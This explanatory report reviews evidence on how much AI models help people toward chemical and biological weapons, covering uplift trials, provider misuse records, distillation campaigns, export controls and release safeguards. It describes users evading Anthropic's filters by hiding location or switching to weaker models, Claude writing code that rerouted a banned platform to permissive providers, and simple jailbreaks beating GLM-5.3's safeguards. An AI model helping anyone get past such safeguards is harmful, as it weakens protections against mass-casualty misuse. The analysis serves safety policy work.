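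With so few people, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in the model's favour about 26% of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the final gap. The observations of how the model helped or misled people are more useful than the totals. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment didn't have. The later text answers avoided this but were often so long that they slowed people down. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that small trials should focus on recording such effects rather than on statistical significance.

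### Larger effects on written questions

Novices gain far more from models when the task is to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices' odds of answering correctly were 4.16 times as high with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high.

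| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | Not compared here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | No expert score |

Models gave an advantage on seven of the eight test sets. The exception was the long virology task, for which the researchers had given every participant the scientific paper containing the key method, removing the hardest part of the search. A model's uplift therefore depends heavily on how much help the control group already has.

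The design was weaker than Active Site's. Ten people without a scientific background answered all the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without models, which means that much of the headline result depends on how those ten worked. Only the 47 people who did the long computer tasks were randomly assigned to one condition. All participants also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried.

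The trial's finding on safeguards needs similar caution. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in bypassing safeguards, and they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use. But they inferred this by using software to label whatever participants happened to write. The software also found signs of refusals in the answers of 22% of the control group, who had no model that could refuse. Exam questions are also less openly harmful than a request for help with an attack, so a provider's filters may treat the two differently.

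Models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, about twice the score of novices with models. Someone answering a written question can copy a model's answer, and does worse than the model mainly by distrusting it when it is right. In a laboratory, the novice has to produce the result, so success also depends on how well they describe problems and carry out the advice. Scoring further widens the gap between written and laboratory results, because an exam gives credit for every correct answer, while a laboratory trial may record a failure for someone who completed nine steps out of ten.

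### Trials that ask for a plan

In other trials, participants write a plan for a fictional attack and experts judge it. Like an exam, this is a written task, but the plan's many parts must fit together, and judges can reject it for one serious error. Uplift has generally been smaller in these trials than on exams.

RAND published the first well-known trial in 2024. It assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with the internet alone or with one of two models from the summer of 2023. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (P = 0.64). The teams used the public versions of the models and complained about refusals, so the trial partly measured the models' safeguards. OpenAI's trial the same year avoided this problem by using a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did written tasks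 about creating a biological threat, and the small gains from the model were not statistically significant.

Anthropic later found larger effects. In its trial for the May 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, people using Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections partly because of this result. But its early trials had only about eight to ten participants, so one unusually good or bad plan could change an average a lot. In an earlier trial from the same year, even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

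*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger trial, run by Amazon. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Its 527 participants had little training in the relevant science, and 139 of them worked on biology. One group planned with a pre-release frontier model from the start, another had only the internet, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The researchers could therefore separate the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. Experts scored the plans without knowing which group had written them.

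The model gave "material uplift" only in the radiological field, where Amazon added safeguards and found in a retest that the model no longer exceeded the limits. It gave no such uplift in biology, although the experts rated its instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the biology plans, so good explanations did not reliably lead to better plans.

"No material uplift" is a narrower finding than "no uplift". An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people created plans and when they revised them. In chemistry, the model helped people revise the operational parts of their plans, but this did not count because there was no such gain when people created plans. This strict rule makes a company less likely to act on noise, but it can also miss a real effect that is moderate or limited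 to one kind of help.

### People who already have some expertise

Most trials recruit novices because there are so many of them, but people with some training may gain more because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts in neighbouring subjects may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In OpenAI's 2024 trial, the model raised the accuracy of biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, so the trial is only weak evidence of a difference between the groups.

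Anthropic's later trials give firmer evidence that models help trained people with written tasks. In its trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did 1.97 times as well on a written virology task with the model as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a similar group using the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for people with only the internet. Experts judged that even the best plans were not fully workable. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists, so it is unclear how much of this help would carry over to laboratory work.

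Evidence about experts matters most for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that the model was unlikely to meet this threshold. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed with that conclusion but criticised how Anthropic had reached it. Anthropic relied mainly on specialists who found the model's strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance inadequate. Some tests may have used fewer than ten specialists, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few, choosing different specialists could change the conclusion.

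The reviewers also doubted that one automated test, on analysing and designing RNA sequences, had shown the model's full ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a limit of a million tokens, which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems with more computation, so the score may understate what a determined user could get from the model. Anthropic could check this cheaply by rerunning the test with a larger limit.

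Their last objection was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outside evaluators a near-final version of the model to test for other dangers. Readers of a system card cannot check whether the experts' comments support the verdict, but an outside group with access to the unpublished results could. The same is true of a low-risk verdict on a cheap model.

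### Which models the trials used

Almost all of the published evidence comes from models that were at or near the frontier when the trial began.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory work | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models of mid-2025 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Laboratory work | OpenAI o1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Exams and computer tasks | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini |
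| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Attack plans | One unnamed pre-release model |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Small groups | Acquisition plans | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Anthropic, later trials | Biologists with doctorates | Written virology tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, Mythos Preview |
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Attack plans | Two models from summer 2023 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists, 50 students | Written biology tasks | GPT-4 |
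| Meta, 2024 | Teams of two | Attack plans | Llama 3 |

None of these trials measured how much a small distilled model helps. The trials by Active Site and by Zhang and colleagues both offered o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, but participants could switch between models freely and neither team reported separate results for it. Active Site blocked every model from other companies, which excluded DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama.

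Meta's trial appears to be the only published one with an open-weight model. Teams of two spent six hours planning a fictional chemical or biological attack, with or without Llama 3, a model now more than two years old. Meta found no significant uplift. Meta also mentions an uplift trial in its documentation for Llama 4 but gives no figures. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss did not include a trial with people.

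Anthropic's trial of May 2025 is the closest thing to a test of a cheaper model. People with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high as the internet-only group, compared with 2.53 times for people with the more expensive Opus 4. If those figures are right, Sonnet 4 gave a bit less than half of Opus 4's improvement (0.70 against 1.53). The groups were too small to make that fraction reliable, and Sonnet 4 was a mid-range model, not a very cheap one like Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna.

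### Inferring the uplift of a cheap model

Without direct trials, the usual assumption is that a cheap model helps people about as much as an older frontier model with a similar benchmark score. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly matched Opus 4.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Opus 4.1 was available in the last week of the Active Site trial. By this reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 would help a novice in the lab about as much as the models in that trial did.

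Even if the reasoning is sound, the estimate is no more precise than the trial behind it. If a cheap model matches the Active Site models, its ratio is somewhere between 0.74 and 2.62, which covers both slightly hindering people and substantially helping them. A developer therefore can't show that its cheap model gives no uplift by saying it is "only as capable as" a model from a trial that found no significant uplift.

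The reasoning also assumes that benchmark scores predict uplift, and the trials give little support for this. The models in the Active Site trial already outscored most virologists on exams. Forecasters expected them to more than double the completion rate, but it did not rise. Two models with the same score can differ in how well they handle a vague question, read a photograph of a failed experiment or keep track of a problem over several weeks. Novices depend on these abilities, but exams seldom test them.

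The error could go in either direction. A small model trained heavily on exam-like questions might match an older flagship's score but give worse help over a long project, much as GPT-5.6 Luna fell behind Sol on multi-step cyberattacks. But newer training methods may make a cheap model released in 2026 better than a 2025 flagship at interpreting confused questions. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models handle poor prompts better, which makes this plausible, though their finding does not separate cheap models from expensive ones.

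People also have more practice with AI now than the trial participants had in 2025, and they can connect a model to search engines and specialised biology software. The trial result for an old flagship may therefore understate how much the same model, or a cheap equivalent, would help someone today. Benchmark matching is still better than assuming that a small model is harmless because of its size. It gives a reasonable first guess about which models to test in a trial, but it cannot replace the trial.

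A direct test would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a cheap model or a flagship. Time and the number of participants are bigger obstacles than cost. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The trial took four people more than a year, and a developer may release several generations of cheap models in that time. Comparing two models would require even more participants than comparing a model with the internet, because the difference is likely to be smaller. Researchers could reduce the number by measuring how far each person gets, not only who finishes.

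A quicker but partial test would use the transcripts that Active Site already has. Researchers could put the novices' questions to a cheap model and have experts grade its advice against that of the 2025 flagship models. This would test the model on the vague and mistaken questions that novices actually ask, but it would not show what people could do with the advice.

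## Records of real use and of copying

Trials with volunteers can measure how much a model would help someone, but not whether people who mean harm use one. Providers of hosted models have some evidence on this, because every request passes through their computers, but they have published little of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases from biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its product for biological weapons work.

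### Five biology cases on a hosted model

The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. They reached Claude through resellers or by hiding their location.

| Who used Claude | What they wanted | What Anthropic's filters did |
|---|---|---|
| A reseller platform for dozens of life scientists, some with military ties | A grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous | Blocked every exchange about the application |
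| A researcher at a credible institution | Weeks of help planning and analysing work on an animal virus with pandemic potential | Blocked such work on stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| One customer of another reseller | A grant application for research on how a virus evades immunity, with the stated aim of weakening it | Allowed it, and Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour |
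| A state-supported researcher | Software for designing molecules based on venoms, with a stated medical aim | Allowed most of it |
| A researcher on a national programme | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports on the work | Allowed most of it |

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The same experiment can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, so the requests alone rarely show whether a scientist means harm.

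Anthropic was worried about the circumstances. The grant application that its filters blocked seemed to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the identity of the toxins vague in official progress reports. These are reasons for suspicion, but some of the evidence also has an innocent explanation. A scientist in a blocked country has to hide their location to use Claude for any research. Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to decide what their work was for.

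Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concludes that state-linked scientists regularly get around its restrictions to do research with both peaceful and military uses, but it does not claim that Claude has brought a biological attack closer.

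These users had scientific training and in some cases laboratories, unlike the novices in most uplift trials. Anthropic designed its filters mainly to stop novices from making known weapons, which is why the filters did not block the venom and toxin work. It now thinks it can safely offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. The developer of an open-weight model cannot impose such a check on people who download it.

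Even on hosted models, a ban may only move the work elsewhere. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days, then rerouted the platform's biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change. Claude also helped edit papers from the virus research that its filters had blocked at the grant stage, so the project had evidently continued.

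### Questions to ChatGPT

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or build biological weapons since the previous summer, according to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

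Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some of them were probably curious, writing fiction or testing the filters. Asking a question takes almost no effort, whereas the scientists in Anthropic's cases spent weeks on their projects. An easy guide may also be wrong, and in the Active Site trial even people with good equipment and several models usually failed at the harder laboratory tasks. The account is therefore better evidence about the safeguards than about the danger, since it shows that plainly dangerous questions reached a widely used hosted model and that some of them got detailed answers.

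The Journal also reported that executives had told staff the models should not refuse too often, because that would obstruct health researchers. Anthropic faced the same conflict when it allowed the venom research.

### Small and self-hosted models in the record

In the clearest biology case involving a cheap model, a researcher used Sonnet 4 until Anthropic retired it, then moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's filters block the most dangerous virus research on its stronger models, and the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these weaker ones instead.

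Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies, and much less than a stronger model would have given. This is plausible for a trained scientist with a laboratory, but the estimate rests on Anthropic's own reading of the transcripts, with no comparison group. The case shows that strict safeguards on a flagship model can push a determined user towards a cheaper model with weaker ones. Anthropic has since released Haiku 5.5 with the stronger protections, which gives such users less reason to switch to its newest cheap model, though an open-weight model of similar ability would still be available.

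Records of cybercrime document actual damage. Anthropic reports that suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Across the cyber cases in its report, attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Real criminal operations therefore involved Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line, although this does not establish that attackers used it for the difficult work.

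In one fraud, a Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. At least 25,000 people chatted with these profiles during two weeks in April 2026. The studio also paid real people to take part, and used a small, less capable model from another company to suggest short replies for them to send. Criminal businesses can save money by giving simple tasks to cheap models.

Anthropic also came across a self-hosted model in a case involving conventional weapons. A defence researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radars and planning attacks on air defences, then connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic learned of this model because the researcher was also using Claude. If the researcher had used only the self-hosted model, no AI company would have had a record of the project.

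No published case appears to connect a downloaded model with an attempt to make a biological weapon. Researchers have tested whether open-weight models would help with such an attempt, but those tests are not evidence of real use.

### Why few known cases is weak evidence

eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that whoever runs a downloaded model is responsible for logging and monitoring its use. A company may do this carefully, but someone planning a crime has no reason to. The developer who published the weights does not receive the requests.

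Suppose that people have made $n$ attempts to misuse a type of model and that each has an independent chance $d$ of becoming publicly known. The probability that the public hears of none is

$$P(\text{no known cases}) = (1-d)^n$$

As an invented example, if people try to misuse a hosted model 20 times and each attempt has a 50% chance of being discovered, the probability of hearing about none is about one in a million. If the attempts take place on private computers and the chance is 2%, the probability is 67%. Someone who began by thinking that 20 private attempts and no attempts were equally likely should still give the 20 attempts a probability of 40% after hearing of none. A lack of recorded cases is therefore weak evidence that there were none when attempts are unlikely to be discovered.

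Police could still find a private model on a seized computer, and a large attack would be obvious whatever tools the attackers used. The lack of any known mass-casualty attack planned with AI is therefore much better evidence than the lack of known planning. It supports the view that such attacks are still difficult or that few people attempt them, but it gives no reason to think that private models would be useless to someone who did.

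Records of hosted models' use are incomplete as well. Some customers have arrangements under which nobody stores the content of their requests, and the platform for life scientists used such a service. A provider also finds more misuse the harder it looks, so a long list of cases may reflect good monitoring. Comparing the number of published cases for Claude with the number for a downloadable model would therefore unfairly favor the downloadable model, because its developer cannot see how people use it.

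### Copying campaigns

Providers' logs also contain evidence of unlicensed distillation, which can copy some of a hosted model's abilities into a model the provider does not control. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An individual request could look harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns by their volume, repetition and narrow focus across many accounts. It then linked them to the companies through network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms.

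In September Anthropic reported further campaigns by seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | None reported | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
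| Xiaomi | None reported | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total given |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. The September figures total about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. This does not show that copying grew twelvefold, because the figures cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

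Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers as their own. If so, an evaluator who tested one of their hosted models might have tested Claude without knowing it. Running the published weights, as CAISI did with Chinese models when it measured their safeguards, avoids this problem.

The campaigns mostly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. But Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation from a frontier model could help a student model acquire dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. This fits the experiments in which student models picked up exam knowledge from unrelated text. Anthropic doesn't quantify the effect, so it is unclear how much hazardous knowledge of biology a student model would gain.

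Stronger safeguards on the teacher model seem to limit what others can copy from it in a sensitive field. Z.ai tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after the model's safeguards made the results worse. It switched to the older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's top model because, Anthropic says, Z.ai's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. This resembles the virus researcher's move to cheaper models, and it suggests that how much others can copy depends on the least protected strong model.

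### The American advisory and the new defences

The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI took up the accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

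The agencies advise American companies to watch for suspicious accounts, share information about them, and subtly alter answers to suspected copiers so that the data is less useful. Honest customers mistaken for copiers might then receive worse answers without knowing why.

Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies write that DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among these, but those models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek might have used them for later updates to V3, but the dates as given cannot be right. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot used. That model is open-weight, so training on its answers is hardly comparable to using fraudulent accounts. These problems are a reason not to treat every item as established, though they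 do not refute the main accusation.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that, according to "early evidence", new methods had reduced the data copiers collected by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold fall in reasoning tokens extracted. These tokens are the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and they are especially useful for training a student model.

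Even a 99% reduction could leave a lot of material. One per cent of 190 million exchanges is 1.9 million, and Mansurov and colleagues found measurable gains in small student models after training on only 3,000 answers. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic measured reasoning tokens rather than exchanges, and a commercial developer wants far more than a few points on a school exam. Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, so the measured fall would be larger than the real one if copiers moved to methods it has not discovered. The defences also cannot recover what companies collected before October.

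UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Copying could explain part of this narrowing, but so could better training methods or more computing power. If copying matters as much as the agencies believe and the new defences work, the gap should widen again for models trained after October 2026.

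### Replies and interests

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that China's foreign ministry had used those terms to describe the US advisory's claims.

The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and said some of them have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. It also offered to discuss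 the matter in the AI talks the two governments had agreed to hold.

Both sides accept that distillation is a legitimate method. Anthropic says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about permission and how the companies got access. The ministry's general defence of distillation does not address the allegations of false identities and stolen payment cards. Fortune (2026) described the February accusation as one of violating corporate law, but Anthropic referred to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Some of the alleged conduct, such as paying with stolen cards, goes beyond breaking a company's terms and may be unlawful even if distillation is not.

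Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusations because the companies it accuses sell competing models, often for much less. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its September report. Anthropic also cites the campaigns to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors. The accusations may still be true, but much of the evidence is in private logs that outsiders cannot examine. The advisory adds some support because it covers several American companies, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from them.

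### Whether copied models lose their safeguards

The most important accusation for misuse is that copied models lack the original's protections. In February Anthropic wrote that such models are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Its researchers later tested a model from Z.ai, one of the accused companies. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

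Z.ai described its precautions differently. It said it had trained or built in protections against malicious requests and would limit the most sensitive functions to approved security partners, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A company can enforce such limits on a model it hosts, but Z.ai has also published the weights of GLM-5.3, and people who run their own copies do not need its approval.

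Evaluators with no stake in Anthropic's sales, including the British and American government institutes and Concordia AI, have also found weak safeguards in Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. So it is well established that these models are easier to misuse than the hosted American models they allegedly copied.

It is much less clear that copying is the cause. Service safeguards never pass to a student model, even when a company distils its own model. Distillation experiments suggest that few refusals pass through ordinary text, but a developer can train the student to refuse. A model can also be easy to misuse without any copying, as OpenAI found when it removed the refusals from its own gpt-oss.

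The accused companies also differ, which suggests that their own choices matter. NIST (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 appeared to resist jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models in its tests. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro was much safer in normal use than its April version, even though Anthropic says that DeepSeek was copying Claude on a large scale in July. A developer can evidently improve its safeguards while copying another company's model. But copying lets a company gain abilities faster than it would alone, and the company may not use what it saves to improve safety.

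To isolate the effect of copying on safeguards, a developer would have to train two models that differ only in whether they were trained on copied answers, and give both the same safety training. Without such a test, there is still good reason to worry about these models' weak safeguards, but little basis for predicting that ending copying would fix the problem.

### What export controls can reach

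The US government has tried to restrict access to hosted models directly. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. US officials later allowed a limited return of the Mythos models, according to an Axios report cited by eWeek.

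The order worked quickly because one company controlled every copy that customers could use. It also cut off American customers, including people who used the models to defend computer systems. Identity checks would allow a narrower rule, and Anthropic already requires them for some suspicious accounts.

No such order could withdraw a published model. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only if governments apply them at the right points. A government can restrict weights before a domestic company publishes them. It can also restrict the hosted models that foreign companies might copy and the chips they use for training. But an American licence rule for Claude does not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own model. Once people in many countries have copies of that model, a later ban would mostly affect those who obey it.

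Chip controls work more slowly. Anthropic argues that they limit both ordinary training and copying, because large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips. That is true, but companies use distillation partly because it takes less computation, so a chip shortage may delay a copier less than a company that develops everything itself. Chip controls might reduce the number or strength of future open-weight models, but they would do almost nothing about existing ones, since some capable models already run on a single gaming graphics card.

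## What developers do before release

Governments and developers can do little about a model once many people have copies of it, so the developer's decisions before release matter a lot. Before releasing a hosted model, the developer mostly has to choose the safeguards around it, which it can tighten later. The developer of an open-weight model must also decide whether to publish it.

### How Anthropic's cheaper models got stronger protections

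In May 2025 Anthropic released two models from the same family under different safety standards. It released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of uplift that ASL-3 describes. It released the cheaper Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Sonnet 4's successor, Sonnet 4.5, came out under ASL-3 in September.

For Haiku 4.5, released that October, Anthropic relied on automated "rule-out" tests, meant to confirm that a model does not need the ASL-3 standard. The model performed about as well as Sonnet 4 and stayed well below the ASL-3 thresholds, so Anthropic released it under ASL-2. It still had built-in safeguards. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, on subjects that included biological weapons, it failed at most 5% of the time on any subject, compared with up to 25% on some subjects for its predecessor. But Anthropic kept its strictest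 biology filters for stronger models, and a virus researcher whose work those filters blocked later turned to Haiku 4.5.

In 2026 Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but was unsure how much it might speed up people who already had expertise. It still gave Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 the protections it used for Opus 5. In October it extended them to its cheapest line with Haiku 5.5.

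| Model | Released | Protections against chemical and biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | ASL-3 |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | ASL-2 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | ASL-3, with broader filters than Opus 5 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Same as Opus 5 |

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons (CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). On three automated tests related to CB-1, Sonnet 5.5 scored close to the more expensive Opus 5.5. On four such tests, Haiku 5.5 roughly matched or beat Sonnet 5 but did worse than Opus 5.

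Anthropic tested both Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 with automated tests alone, without the experts and volunteers who help to test its frontier models. These tests are a more adequate basis for the decision about Haiku 5.5, because a mistake would matter less. If the tests of Haiku 4.5 missed a dangerous ability, Anthropic released it with too little protection. If Haiku 5.5 is less dangerous than Anthropic assumes, the main consequence is that its filters sometimes obstruct honest biologists.

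This reasoning does not extend to CB-2, where Anthropic decided on limited evidence that Haiku 5.5 did not need more protection. Anthropic estimates that the model is worse at developing novel weapons than Opus 5, and much worse than Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Since none of those models meets CB-2, it concludes that Haiku 5.5 doesn't either. The argument is reasonable, but any mistake about the larger models carries over to the small one, and outside reviewers had already criticised how Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1. Small models can also be unexpectedly good at part of a task. Haiku 5.5 beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones.

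A difference between cheap and expensive models also remains at the higher level. Opus 5.5 has broader filters that limit biology research with both good and harmful uses, and Sonnet 5.5 does not have them. Yet Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general ability, just behind Opus 5.5 at 169.12. A scientist whose research Opus 5.5 blocks could try Sonnet 5.5, much as the virus researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. Anthropic justifies the difference by saying that Sonnet 5.5 is much weaker at the work behind novel weapons and struggles with long, open-ended research. If that is right, such a scientist would lose a good deal by switching.

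OpenAI also no longer assumes that a small model needs less protection. When it rated the whole GPT-5.6 family High in biology in July 2026, even Luna, the cheapest member, needed safeguards before release.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can also sell the same model in a restricted and a less restricted version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and critical software, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. In June it released the next model both as Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy, and as Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted and which only approved organisations could use.

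Automated classifiers check each conversation with Fable for signs of misuse. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, another Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and in those sessions Fable was effectively as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic's earlier filters had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it went further with Fable because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Its Mythos models, for example, beat specialised protein models on a gene therapy design problem without specific training for the task. So Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including many harmless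 ones. Anthropic later narrowed the filter to reduce these false alarms.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that, in the current version, flagged biology requests normally go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. Companies that build products on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. The fallback limits a user to what the weaker model can do, so its safety depends on that model. Opus 5 has its own ASL-3 protections, which should stop a plain request for help with a known weapon. A more ambiguous request may still get an answer from Opus 5.

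The classifiers for distillation work the same way. A company that tries to train a student model on Fable's answers gets answers from Opus 4.8, a weaker teacher, instead. Like the other classifiers, these work only on requests they recognise.

Researchers who need more can apply for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and for life sciences. In June, Anthropic planned to lift only the biology and chemistry safeguards for approved biologists and keep the cybersecurity ones, since biologists do not need help attacking networks. Vetting addresses a problem that filters cannot solve, because an honest scientist and a dangerous one may ask the same question. However, it depends on how well people and institutions are checked, and an approved laboratory may still employ someone with bad intentions.

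Anthropic also keeps records of Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to detect attacks spread over many requests. It is developing a way to run the same monitoring on data that stays on a customer's own computers. Until that is ready, some customers can keep an arrangement under which Anthropic stores nothing, and misuse by those customers would be harder to find.

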